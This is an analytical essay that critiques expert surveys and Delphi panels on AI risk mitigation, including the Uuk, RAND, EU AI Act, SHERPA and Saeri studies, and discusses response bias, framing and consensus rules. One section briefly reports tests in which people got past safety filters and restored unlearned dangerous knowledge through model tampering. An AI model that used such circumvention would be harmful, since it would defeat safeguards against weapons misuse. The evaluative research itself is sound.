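Uuk and colleagues also reported that at least 91 per cent of the experts thought each measure technically feasible. They counted everyone who had not ticked "not feasible", including those who had answered "I don't know". A quarter of the experts gave that answer about using unlearning to reduce weapons risks. Only 24 of the 76 commented on feasibility, and some of them considered unlearning too new and not robust enough. The figure therefore shows that few experts ruled out any one measure, not that nearly all of them believed it could be done.

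### The 2023 forerunner

The survey built on an earlier one, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), in which 51 of 92 invited experts said how far they agreed with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The paper uses this term for companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks.

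On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with each statement, and 98 per cent agreed that the companies should commission third-party audits of their models. Respondents disagreed in only 4.5 per cent of 2,285 ratings. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement.

Respondents to the 2023 survey judged whether practices were desirable, not whether they would prevent much harm. Uuk and colleagues improved on this by asking whether measures reduce particular risks and by collecting reasons, which the 2023 survey had not done.

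Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, but they called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They argued that a survey can first identify the practices with broad support, and others can then work out the details. That is a sensible way to set an agenda, but the support may not last once someone fills in the details. Much of the support for audits did not, at least among the companies that would have had to pay for them.

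The agree-or-disagree format is still popular. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements about the levels of risk or capability that should trigger action. The experts generally agreed, for example, that neither companies nor governments should set such thresholds alone. Like most of the 2023 statements, this is a judgement about how decisions should be made, so no later measurement could show it to be true or false.

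### An assumption that removes the main difficulties

Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to imagine that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. They wanted to keep guesses about politics and enforcement out of the ratings. Otherwise, one expert might have rated audits low because they seemed useless and another because they seemed unlikely to become law, and readers couldn't have told which reason was behind a low rating.

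But this means that the ratings answer only the question of whether a safeguard would work if well carried out. Suppose an expert thinks that good audits would halve a risk. The same expert sees a 60 per cent chance that the law will require audits, a 50 per cent chance that auditors will then do them well, and a 70 per cent chance that the regulator will be competent. If audits achieve nothing unless all three conditions hold, the expected reduction is

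$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.105,$$

or about 10 per cent. This expert could honestly tick "strongly agree".

The experts were told to assume good execution when rating the measures, which meant setting aside worries they raised in their comments. Those comments suggest that the assumption matters a great deal for the measures that scored highest. Experts pointed out that auditors have no standard methods and need to be both independent and skilled. Several thought the value of a risk assessment depends heavily on who carries it out, since a company assessing its own model has an interest in releasing it.

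It also makes the ratings hard to refute. If audits become compulsory and incidents don't fall, someone who agreed with the item can say the audits were badly done. An organiser could prevent this by describing the audit in as much detail as the medical panels used to describe their patients.

### How measures got on the list

Uuk and colleagues drew up their list from academic papers, company reports and policy documents. They considered, among other things, whether a measure could plausibly reduce the risks, whether it had worked in related fields, and whether experts had recommended it for similar risks. They then had 15 participants at a conference in California rate 37 measures and used the results to refine the list. The final list had 27 measures.

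A list chosen this way will get high average ratings almost regardless of what the experts know, because it consists of measures that experts already recommend. For example, the 2023 survey is a source for many of them, including incident reporting, and Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both articles. Uuk and colleagues also found some of the people they invited by looking up who wrote key papers. A few respondents may therefore have been rating their own proposals, and their agreement would not be independent support for those measures.

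This affects the average rating more than the differences between measures, because all 27 went through the same selection. The finding that experts rated incident reporting much higher than unlearning is therefore more informative than the finding that they consider a wide range of measures effective.

One rating gives a rough idea of how readily the experts agreed. Thirty-six per cent agreed that "advanced information security", which meant protecting a company's unreleased models from thieves and disloyal staff, would effectively reduce harmful bias. It is hard to see how this would do much about discrimination. Some experts may have had an indirect route in mind, such as a thief releasing a model without its protections. Others perhaps just tend to agree with measures that sound sensible. Future surveys could check for this by including a few measures that should have no effect on a given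 risk.

Another reason for doubt is that the article describes "sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures" in identical words, as telling a regulator how a company makes high-stakes decisions. (A safety case is normally a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) For democratic processes, 50 per cent of the experts agreed that sharing safety cases would help, and 61 per cent agreed that transparent governance structures would. If the experts saw the same descriptions, the gap must come from the names or from chance.

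### Who was asked and who answered

Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, and a quarter of them replied. Nobody knows what the rest think, but it is possible to work out how much their answers could matter. Let $N$ be the number invited, $n$ the number who answered, and $a$ the number who agreed. The share of everyone invited who would have agreed must lie between

$$\frac{a}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a + (N-n)}{N}.$$

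For audits against weapons risks, 66 of 76 respondents agreed (87 per cent in the table). The true share could be anywhere from 22 per cent (66 of 303), if all 227 non-respondents would have disagreed, to 97 per cent (293 of 303), if they all would have agreed. The width of this range, 75 points, depends only on the response rate.

Neither extreme is likely. Most of the 303 support audits if at least 38 per cent of the non-respondents do. That seems fairly safe to assume, but claiming that nearly nine in ten experts agree would require much stronger assumptions. The 2023 survey is less affected by non-response, because more than half of those invited replied. Since 98 per cent of its respondents supported audits, support among everyone invited would be about 54 per cent even if every non-respondent was opposed.

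Industry experts were the most clearly underrepresented group. They made up 17.2 per cent of the people invited (about 52) but 7.9 per cent of those who answered (six). Roughly 12 per cent of the invited industry experts replied, compared with 28 per cent of everyone else. If industry experts had made up 17.2 per cent of the sample and all rejected audits, while everyone else agreed at the reported rate, support for audits would have dropped from 87 per cent to 72. So the shortage of industry replies alone could not have reversed the result.

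Industry experts might not have been more critical. In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents from AI companies agreed with the statements more than the others did, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. But the survey chose people with a record in AI safety and governance, and an engineer or a lawyer at the same company might have answered quite differently.

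A more serious problem for the 87 per cent figure is that only 12 of the 76 respondents worked on weapons risks, though all 76 rated them. Ten respondents did not agree that audits would help, so the number of specialists who agreed could be anywhere from two to all 12. An expert on elections may well know a lot about audits, but how much an audit reduces the risk of a biological attack also depends on what would-be attackers find difficult, which the election expert has no particular reason to know. As with the surgeons who rated their own operations, reporting the specialists' ratings separately would help.

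Uuk and colleagues acknowledged several of these problems. They wrote that academics and people from non-profits may worry more about AI than people in industry do, that the most worried people might be overrepresented because so many AI safety experts responded, and that the survey may have missed practical views on feasibility. They called for larger samples and for direct evidence of whether the measures work. They defended the survey by pointing to the range of expertise in the sample and the combination of ratings with written reasons. Later tests of the safeguards show that the written reasons are the most useful part of the survey.

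### From "perceived as effective" to "effective"

Uuk and colleagues wanted research on safeguards, including this survey, to inform the AI Act's code of practice, which tells developers of general-purpose models how to comply with the law. When the survey appeared in November 2024, the code was due by May 2025.

The wording of the finding became stronger as it moved from the results towards policy. In the abstract, experts "perceived" many measures as effective. The title refers simply to "Effective Mitigations". The summary lists eight priority measures with the share of experts who agreed that each "would effectively reduce systemic risk", and mentions only later, among the limitations, that this assumes the measures are carried out well. It also recommends that the law require incident reporting and independent oversight. That month the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit where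 three of the survey's authors worked, sent recommendations to the organisers of an AI summit in France. It listed research "on effective risk mitigation measures for general-purpose AI systems" among its recent work. This was very probably the survey, but the description doesn't mention experts or their perceptions.

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues similarly announced "broad expert consensus" and "overwhelming support" in *New Survey*, a summary for their research institute's website. Both phrases are accurate if readers remember that the consensus was among 51 people and was about what companies should do.

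Audits then became the most disputed part of the code. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, wanted the code to require an outside assessment before release unless a developer had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some industry bodies objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments in the third draft. Two years earlier, nearly everyone surveyed, including people from AI companies, had agreed that companies should commission audits. The responses differ partly because trade associations and safety researchers are different groups, and partly because it is much easier to agree to an audit before anyone has said who does it, who pays and whether it can delay a release.

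Soder and Oueslati argued from the failures of internal checks at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing, and from EU laws that already require outside assessment of medical devices and machinery, rather than from expert surveys. These comparisons also have weaknesses, since an AI model is not much like a machine. But readers can examine the comparisons themselves, whereas they can assess a percentage of experts only by assessing the experts.

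The final code contains much of what the survey's respondents had favoured. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers must assess serious risks before putting a model on the market and keep monitoring them afterwards. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering training data and releasing models in stages among the safeguards that developers may use. The human rights organisation WITNESS welcomed the code's provisions for outside testing but regretted that it lacked a stronger requirement for third-party evaluation.

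None of this shows that the survey influenced the code. AI companies had already promised the White House in 2023 to have outsiders test their models and to share information about risks, so the drafters could have taken the same ideas from those promises. Rishi Bommasani, one of the survey's authors, was also involved in the code, but the survey had begun earlier and the article describes the two as unrelated.

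### Ratings compared with later tests

Researchers have since measured how well some of the technical safeguards work. Their tests mostly concern dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, so the results are best compared with the experts' ratings for weapons risks.

Filtering, which 84 per cent of the experts thought would help, has done well. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes filters that screen requests to a model and its answers. In an automated test, the filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests and raised its computing costs by about a quarter. In a public trial soon afterwards, a few participants still got past the filters. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the public trial let outsiders test it too.

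Data curation had 71 per cent support. In *Deep Ignorance*, also from 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with and without documents about dangerous biology. The models trained on the filtered data knew much less about that subject but did about as well as the others on unrelated ones. Later attempts to teach them the missing material had little success for a long time. The models were small, and filtering is not enough when a model can look the information up, but the result was better than many people had expected.

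Half of the experts thought unlearning would help. Che, Casper and colleagues tested several unlearning methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* and found that the removed knowledge was easy to restore, so the methods offered little protection for models that anyone can download and alter. Unlearning may still make a model safer when the developer keeps control of it.

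The experts therefore put the weakest of the three safeguards last. This is mildly encouraging, but someone ranking the three at random would also put the weakest last one time in three. The tests also measured what a model knows or will answer, while the survey asked about risk reduction. A filter that stops 95 per cent of attempts reduces risk by much less than 95 per cent if the attackers who get through are the most capable. "Data curation" also includes more than removing documents about dangerous biology, so the test covered only part of what the experts rated.

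The written comments are easier to compare with the tests because they were more specific. Some experts worried that unlearned abilities could be recovered, and they were right. Others warned that filtering dangerous material out of the training data might damage a model's general abilities. *Deep Ignorance* found no such damage, at least in small models. One correct prediction and one doubtful one are too few to judge the experts' reasoning, but a reader of the comments would at least have known what to test. The 50 per cent figure for unlearning gave no such guidance. It did not even show that the other half thought unlearning would fail, since a quarter of the experts had answered "I don't know".

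There is less evidence about the highest-rated measures, because they are organisational. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This supports the experts' view that audits can find things companies miss. It does not show how many problems the testers overlooked or how much harm the fixes prevented, so we cannot use it to judge whether audits deserved their 87 per cent or the low rating that a RAND panel gave to mandatory audits (see the next section).

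## Policy panels on AI law: RAND, the EU AI Act and SHERPA

In January and February 2025, a few months after Uuk and colleagues published their survey, RAND asked another group of experts about legal measures against AI risks. This time, mandatory audits came out among the worst options. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the results.

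### RAND's panel on American law

The panel had 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy, who answered online over three rounds. They judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might change people's incentives and so reduce the risk of catastrophes such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. The panel considered the desirability and feasibility of most categories uncertain, and its doubts about feasibility had grown by the last round.

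The two categories that did best were incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors did worst. The panel also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on promising measures that don't need the federal government, such as disclosure programmes and safe harbours that protect researchers from legal action when they test models for flaws.

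One possible explanation for the growing doubts is that some of the more hopeful experts left. ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), an outside summary of the report, lists 16 experts instead of 24, and 16 may be the number who finished. If eight people left, the panel could have become more doubtful without anyone changing their mind.

Herding could also have spread pessimism from one round to the next, or the panellists may have been reacting to the news. On 20 January 2025 President Trump took office and revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. An expert who became more doubtful about mandatory federal audits that month had a good reason. An organiser could test whether news or feedback caused the shift by putting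 the questions to a few new experts during the last round. If they were as doubtful as the panel, feedback would probably not be the cause.

### Two verdicts on audits

In Uuk and colleagues' survey, 87 per cent of the experts agreed that third-party audits would reduce weapons risks, but they assumed that the law required the audits and everyone did their job well. RAND's panellists had to consider whether mandatory audits were desirable and whether they were feasible in the United States.

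One person could honestly give both answers. Suppose an expert thinks that mandatory audits would cut a risk by 50 per cent but have only a 10 per cent chance of being required by Congress, and that incentives for disclosure would cut it by 10 per cent and have an 80 per cent chance of being adopted. The expected reduction is 5 per cent for audits and 8 per cent for disclosure. This expert should prefer audits only if their chance of adoption is above 16 per cent.

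The panels may disagree less than their verdicts on audits suggest. The category RAND's panel liked most, incentives to find and disclose risks, includes bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws. So RAND's panel favoured outside scrutiny too, but objected to making it compulsory. The measure that did best overall with the 76 experts, reporting incidents and sharing security information, is close to that category. The two groups answered different questions and both put disclosure near the top, so that result doesn't seem to depend much on how the organisers framed the question.

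Still, feasibility may not have been the panel's only concern. ThinkTankWeekly reports average effectiveness ratings of 3.3 for influencing AI developers, 3.0 for users who mean no harm and 2.3 for malicious users. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, the panel was lukewarm about effectiveness as well, though these averages cover many measures and audits may have done better or worse. ThinkTankWeekly also says the experts considered nearly all the categories desirable, whereas RAND's own account describes the desirability of most of them as uncertain. RAND's account deserves more trust, and it suggests that some panellists objected to the measures for reasons other than the difficulty of getting them through Congress.

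The rest of the conflict could come from who was asked. Some of Uuk and colleagues' experts may have been rating their own proposals, while RAND recruited American experts in technology and policy, who may have seen more regulations fail. The results cannot show how much this mattered, because each group answered only one of the two questions.

| | Would audits work if well carried out? | Are mandatory audits desirable and feasible in the United States? |
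|---|---|---|
| Experts like Uuk and colleagues' 76 | High ratings | Unknown |
| Experts like RAND's 24 | Unknown | Low ratings |

The question asked explains the conflict if the 76 experts would also have given low ratings in the right-hand column, while the choice of experts explains it if they would have given high ones.

A study could fill in all four cells by recruiting experts from both pools, describing the same audit to everyone and asking each expert both questions in random order. It should ask about desirability and feasibility separately, and define feasibility as the probability that Congress will pass a specified law by a specified date. Comparing the columns would then show how the question affects the answers, and comparing the rows would show how the panel affects them.

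The study would have to be larger than RAND's. If 87 per cent of one pool and 62 per cent of the other agreed that audits work, the organisers would need about 44 people from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 24 from each, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 34 percentage points or more. The effect of the question is easier to measure, because the organisers can compare each expert's two answers directly.

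### American policy before the report appeared

American AI policy changed a good deal in the 13 months between the last round and RAND's publication of the results. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, nearly double the 2024 number. Almost 150 became law, but many of those deal with subjects unrelated to catastrophes, such as deepfakes and biased decision-making.

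California came closest to addressing the risks that RAND had asked about. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offered the state principles for governing the most advanced models, based on "trust but verify". In September, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but does not require outside audits. This fits the panel's view that disclosure is easier to achieve than mandatory audits, although the law makes disclosure compulsory and the panel had favoured incentives.

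In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By the time Romanosky and colleagues pointed decision-makers towards the states, the states had become much more active and the federal government had begun to resist them. A change of government often makes a rating of political feasibility out of date, even when a rating of how well the safeguard works can stay valid. The panel also doubted that comprehensive federal measures would arrive within five to ten years, a forecast that can be checked between 2030 and 2035.

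### A policy Delphi on the EU AI Act

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for policy questions that have no single right answer. The organisers recruit people who are likely to disagree, ask them to rate the options on several scales, such as desirability and feasibility, and collect the arguments on each side. They aim to set out the positions and the assumptions behind them, not to reach agreement. If the panel splits evenly, they report the split and explain it.

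Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used this method to study the future of the EU's AI Act. They invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. The 29 participants came mostly from universities, think tanks and EU institutions, and three came from industry.

To get as many perspectives as possible, the organisers let new people join in the second round, which most Delphi organisers avoid. They also departed from the usual procedure by asking new questions in that round and telling participants only about general findings from the first. The exercise was therefore closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi. Because nobody rated the same statement twice, the results cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. It also means that any agreement did not come from participants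 moving their ratings towards a displayed median.

In the first round, the experts rated how desirable and how probable several developments were, from 1 (very undesirable or very unlikely) to 5 (very desirable or very likely).

| Development | Mean desirability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI treaties or institutions by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions on AI | 4.14 | 2.82 |
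| Public infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of Europe's AI | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach stands the test of time | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Severe restrictions on ever larger models because of safety concerns | 3.33 | 2.68 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability-probability gap and argue that the most desirable policies seem among the least feasible. The ratings only partly support this. The two most desirable developments were among the three least probable, but the least desirable development was also the least probable. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, since a 4 for "desirable" and a 4 for "likely" measure different things. Any list of attractive goals would probably show a similar gap.

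The experts' rating of the AI Office is the most useful for judging safeguards, because the Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In the second round, 84 per cent of the experts said enough resources for the Office and national authorities were important for keeping the law adaptable, a higher share than for any other factor. Yet they rated the chance that the Office would become powerful only slightly above neutral. The 76 experts who endorsed audits had been told to assume a capable regulator, an assumption that other experts considered crucial but were far from sure would hold.

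The European panel also seems to contradict RAND's on voluntary measures, but again both could be right. Eighty per cent of the European experts disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, while RAND's panel put voluntary standards among its two best categories. Europe already had a binding law when its experts answered, whereas the American experts were comparing voluntary standards with laws they did not expect to pass.

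The panel's composition may also have contributed. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of industry respondents could have increased the panel's faith in regulation. Going by the percentages, 16 of 20 people rejected self-regulation and two supported it. Adding seven supporters from industry would have brought the share who rejected it below 60 per cent, the organisers' minimum for consensus, but it would have taken 15 for supporters to outnumber opponents. A more balanced panel could therefore easily have failed to reach consensus, but it probably would not have favoured self-regulation.

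Some of the study's other consensus labels mean less than they seem to, because the organisers added up the two neighbouring answers with the most combined support, even if one of them was "neutral". For example, they reported "high" consensus that severe restrictions on large models were "neutral to unlikely" when 41 per cent had chosen "unlikely" and another 41 per cent had chosen the middle of the scale.

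### SHERPA's missing consensus

*Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-round Delphi in which the EU-funded SHERPA project sought agreement on which ethical problems of AI are most pressing and which remedies should have priority. The project approached 231 experts, most of them European, and collected answers between October 2019 and October 2020.

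In the first round, 41 people listed problems and remedies in their own words. They most often named lack of transparency, lack of privacy, and bias as problems. In the second round, 26 people rated 52 remedies for desirability, feasibility and probability. The organisers averaged the three ratings and kept the 15 remedies with the highest scores. In the last round, 43 people chose up to three of these and explained how to carry them out.

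The experts recognised the same problems but did not agree on remedies. Methods for testing AI systems thoroughly received the most votes, with 16, followed by guidelines and toolkits with 13. People who chose the same remedy often disagreed about who should carry it out and how to measure success. Stahl and colleagues were surprised that no legislation reached the top 15, since regulation was the existing remedy experts had named most often in the first round.

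They suggest that "AI" is too broad a term for experts to agree on remedies, and that the problems are too entangled to solve one at a time. Both explanations are plausible, but the study's design could also have produced this result.

Averaging the three ratings favours remedies that already exist. Suppose a new law scores 4.6 for desirability, 3.4 for feasibility and 2.5 for probability, while an existing code of conduct scores 3.6, 4.2 and 4.2. The code averages 4.0 and the law 3.5, although the experts want the law much more. Stahl and colleagues found that experts rated visible, existing remedies such as codes of conduct as more probable than desirable. Only the top 15 remedies went forward, so nobody could vote for a law in the last round. Many of the scores also differed by less than their margin of error, so which remedies went forward depended partly on chance.

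The last round made consensus almost impossible. A remedy needed 33 votes to win the support of 75 per cent of the 43 participants, but the experts cast only 117 votes in total, so at most three of the 15 remedies could have reached that level. The votes were spread only slightly more unevenly than random choices would be. Cochran's Q, a standard test for this kind of data, suggests that random voting would produce a spread at least as uneven about one time in 20.

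The panel probably largely agreed that the remedies were desirable. The average desirability rating across all 52 was 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for feasibility and 3.21 for probability. If the organisers had asked only about desirability and counted every rating of 4 or 5 as agreement, they might well have announced a broad consensus.

Format had the same effect within a single panel in the European policy Delphi. Citizen participation received one of the highest desirability ratings but came last when the experts had to rank it against four other priorities, though the total scores for all five were close to what random ranking would produce. Ojanen and colleagues had set out to map disagreement but found more agreement or neutrality than they expected, largely on questions where the experts could agree with one statement without giving up another.

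SHERPA also cannot show whether feedback brought the experts closer together, because no round repeated an earlier round's questions. The third round had 17 more participants than the second, and the organisers could not track individual experts' answers across rounds because the ethics committee had required anonymous data.

### Is a failed consensus more informative?

A RAND manual says Delphi was originally meant to help researchers explore whether experts agree. On that view, disagreement is a valid finding. It is sometimes more believable than a finding of agreement, because vague wording, feedback and a like-minded panel all make agreement more likely. Experts who still disagree under those conditions probably lack shared knowledge that would settle the question. Stahl and colleagues also see practical value in their result, since it gives policymakers a reason to stay open to several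 approaches.

But experts can disagree because they read an ambiguous item in different ways or run out of patience with a long questionnaire, and even random answers would produce wide disagreement. A reported split can also hide the fact that a few specialists know the answer, or give a company an excuse to postpone a useful safeguard.

Which result tells us more depends on how easily the format produces consensus. Let $a$ be the probability that a panel reaches consensus if its members share real knowledge, and $b$ the probability that it does so if they don't. Reaching consensus multiplies the odds that they share knowledge by $a/b$, and failing to reach it multiplies those odds by

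$$\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Suppose the items are vague and the threshold is low, so that $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.80. Consensus then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, but failure to reach it cuts them to a quarter. If the format forces people to choose between good options, $a$ might be 0.20 and $b$ 0.05. Consensus would then quadruple the odds, while failure would reduce them by only about 16 per cent.

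SHERPA's last round used a forced-choice format, so its failure to reach consensus is weak evidence of whether the experts knew which remedies work. The COVID-19 panel is nearer the other extreme, since all 98 of its items passed. Readers would have learned more from a single failure than from another success.

RAND's result is harder to interpret. If RAND defined "uncertain" as it does for its medical panels, the word could mean that the experts all chose the middle of the scale or that they split into two camps. A government would want to know which and, if they split, what they disagreed about. If they disagreed about whether auditors can find dangerous flaws, testing auditors on planted flaws would help. If they disagreed about whether Congress will act, the government would have to wait to find out. No experiment would settle a disagreement about whether the state should force companies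 to open their models to outsiders.

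## The 2025 Delphi of 272 experts on AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030. The experts gave numbers, which leave less room for interpretation than labels such as "uncertain", in three online rounds between September and November 2025. The risks ranged from fraud and biased decisions to AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

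### Probabilities with and without mitigations

For each risk, the panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or a vast intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

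| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Panellists claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI becomes good at things like deception or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people.

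Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed at 5 per cent or more for all 24 and above 10 per cent for five: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

### What the panellists imagined

The scenario did not specify any safeguards, so the fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent is not an estimate of what particular safeguards can achieve. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

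The panellists' comments suggest that they had different mitigations in mind. One expert listed controls on computing power, compulsory testing before release and incident reporting as measures against dangerous capabilities. Another, discussing cyberattacks, imagined attackers and defenders both having powerful AI until they reached a sort of balance. A third expected slowing AI progress to provide much of the reduction in risk from AI's own goals, though many people would not call that a pragmatic mitigation. A fourth could hardly think of any measure against false information that was both cost-effective and large enough.

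Suppose all the experts start at 21.5 per cent. Half of them imagine strict licensing and lower their estimate to 5 per cent, while the other half imagine voluntary guidelines and lower theirs to 19. The average is 12 per cent, the same as the panel's, but it doesn't describe the effect of either policy.

Severity ratings fell by a statistically significant amount for all 24 risks. This shows that experts reliably give lower numbers when told that people are trying to reduce a risk. One panellist, who had lowered an estimate by about five points, wondered how much bias there was in shifting by "a round number like 5-10%".

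For some risks, the scenario also assumed that part of the problem was already solved. Competitive dynamics had the steepest proportional fall in the table, about 58 per cent. This is the risk that companies or countries in a race will release unsafe systems, and the race is already less dangerous if they are all making sensible efforts to address risks. The same applies to "governance failure", another of the 24 risks.

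Saeri and colleagues write that they did not ask "which of the many possible mitigations will actually work", and suggest a separate Delphi on that question. They also cannot tell why the larger risks fell further. Those risks may be easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or they may have had more room to fall. The researchers are less careful in their conclusion, where they say experts judged that "pragmatic interventions and sensible regulations" could reduce the worst risks, although the scenario had not mentioned regulations.

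### What counted as a catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after six people tested the questionnaire, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a category, and at least one panellist asked where to put them.

Some panellists thought the world had already crossed even the new threshold. One wrote that cyberattacks already do more economic damage each year than the catastrophic level requires. Some put that level at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over the five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if the rest of the economy were flourishing. Someone who reads the scale this way should give a catastrophe a very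 high probability, while someone who imagines a single disaster that kills a million people may give it 1 per cent.

The published margin of error suggests that the answers did differ this much. For dangerous capabilities, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, or about 4.75 points either side of the middle. If all 120 experts in that field answered, the standard deviation of their estimates was roughly

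$$\frac{4.75 \times \sqrt{120}}{1.96} \approx 27 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Probabilities cannot go below zero, so a spread larger than the average means many experts gave low figures and some gave very high ones. For example, if a fifth of the panel said 80 per cent and everyone else said 7 per cent, the average would be about 21.6 per cent. The typical expert probably gave a figure well below the published average.

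The format may also have raised the lowest estimates. An expert with no idea how harmful a risk is might divide the points evenly, giving 20 to each of the five levels. If a quarter of the experts did this and the rest gave a catastrophe no chance, the average would be 5 per cent. This could partly explain why all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent. It cannot alone explain the risks at the top of the list, which had an average severity of about 3.5 on the five-point scale, because dividing the points evenly gives an average of 3.

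The study also lacks a baseline without AI. Slattery (2026), one of the researchers, announced the results in a forum post, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, where Vasco Grilo asked in a comment how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. Cybercrime and inequality would do enormous damage even if AI stopped improving. If experts would have given similar probabilities for those harms from any cause, readers can learn little from them about how much danger AI adds or how much an AI safeguard could remove.

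### Recruitment and self-declared expertise

Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also let people nominate themselves on a public form and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the database and colleague nominations, where 163 of 826 invited experts (20 per cent) completed the survey. The other 109 panellists presumably came through the public form and professional networks.

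So few people replied that answers from the rest could have changed the result a great deal. If the 163 who responded gave dangerous capabilities the panel's average of 21.5 per cent, and the 663 who didn't would have averaged 5 per cent, the average for everyone invited would be about 8 per cent. Nobody knows what the non-respondents would have said, but Saeri and colleagues accept that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

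Panellists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance, and the researchers checked this with screening questions. Each panellist gave probabilities only for the risks in which they claimed expertise, on average more than eight of the 24. The number of raters ranged from 163 of the 272 experts for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

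Comparing two risks therefore also means comparing two groups of people. Experts gave environmental harm and dangerous capabilities the same 12 per cent chance of catastrophe with mitigations, but the figure for environmental harm comes from the 34 people who considered it their subject. Specialists may know more about their own risk, or they may just worry more about it.

All 272 panellists answered one question, which asked them to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, about twice what random choices would give. Power centralisation, disinformation, loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities came next, leaving environmental harm outside the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but only 20th by severity.

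The panel was also geographically narrow, with 79 per cent of those who gave their region coming from Europe or North America. Only nine panellists said they worked for a leading AI company. Many panellists are among the article's 188 authors. These authors include Elie Alhajjar, a co-author of RAND's Delphi report, and Malcolm Murray, who led the ransomware study, so agreement between these studies is not fully independent.

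### Feedback and pre-filled answers

Between rounds, the panellists saw charts of the group's answers, the other experts' written comments, and a language model's summaries of those comments. In its summary on AI pursuing its own goals, the model wrote that "skepticism dominates" about pragmatic mitigations. The page listed 12 comments beneath this summary, although 125 panellists had claimed expertise in that risk. At least one panellist responded to the summary, so the model's wording may have influenced the experts' judgements of AI.

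The questionnaire also pre-filled each panellist's earlier answers. This saved time in a very long survey, and 214 of the 272 panellists (79 per cent) completed all three rounds. But an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the panellist reconsidered it or just clicked through. Meijering and Tobi also found that reminding panellists of their earlier answers tends to reduce opinion change.

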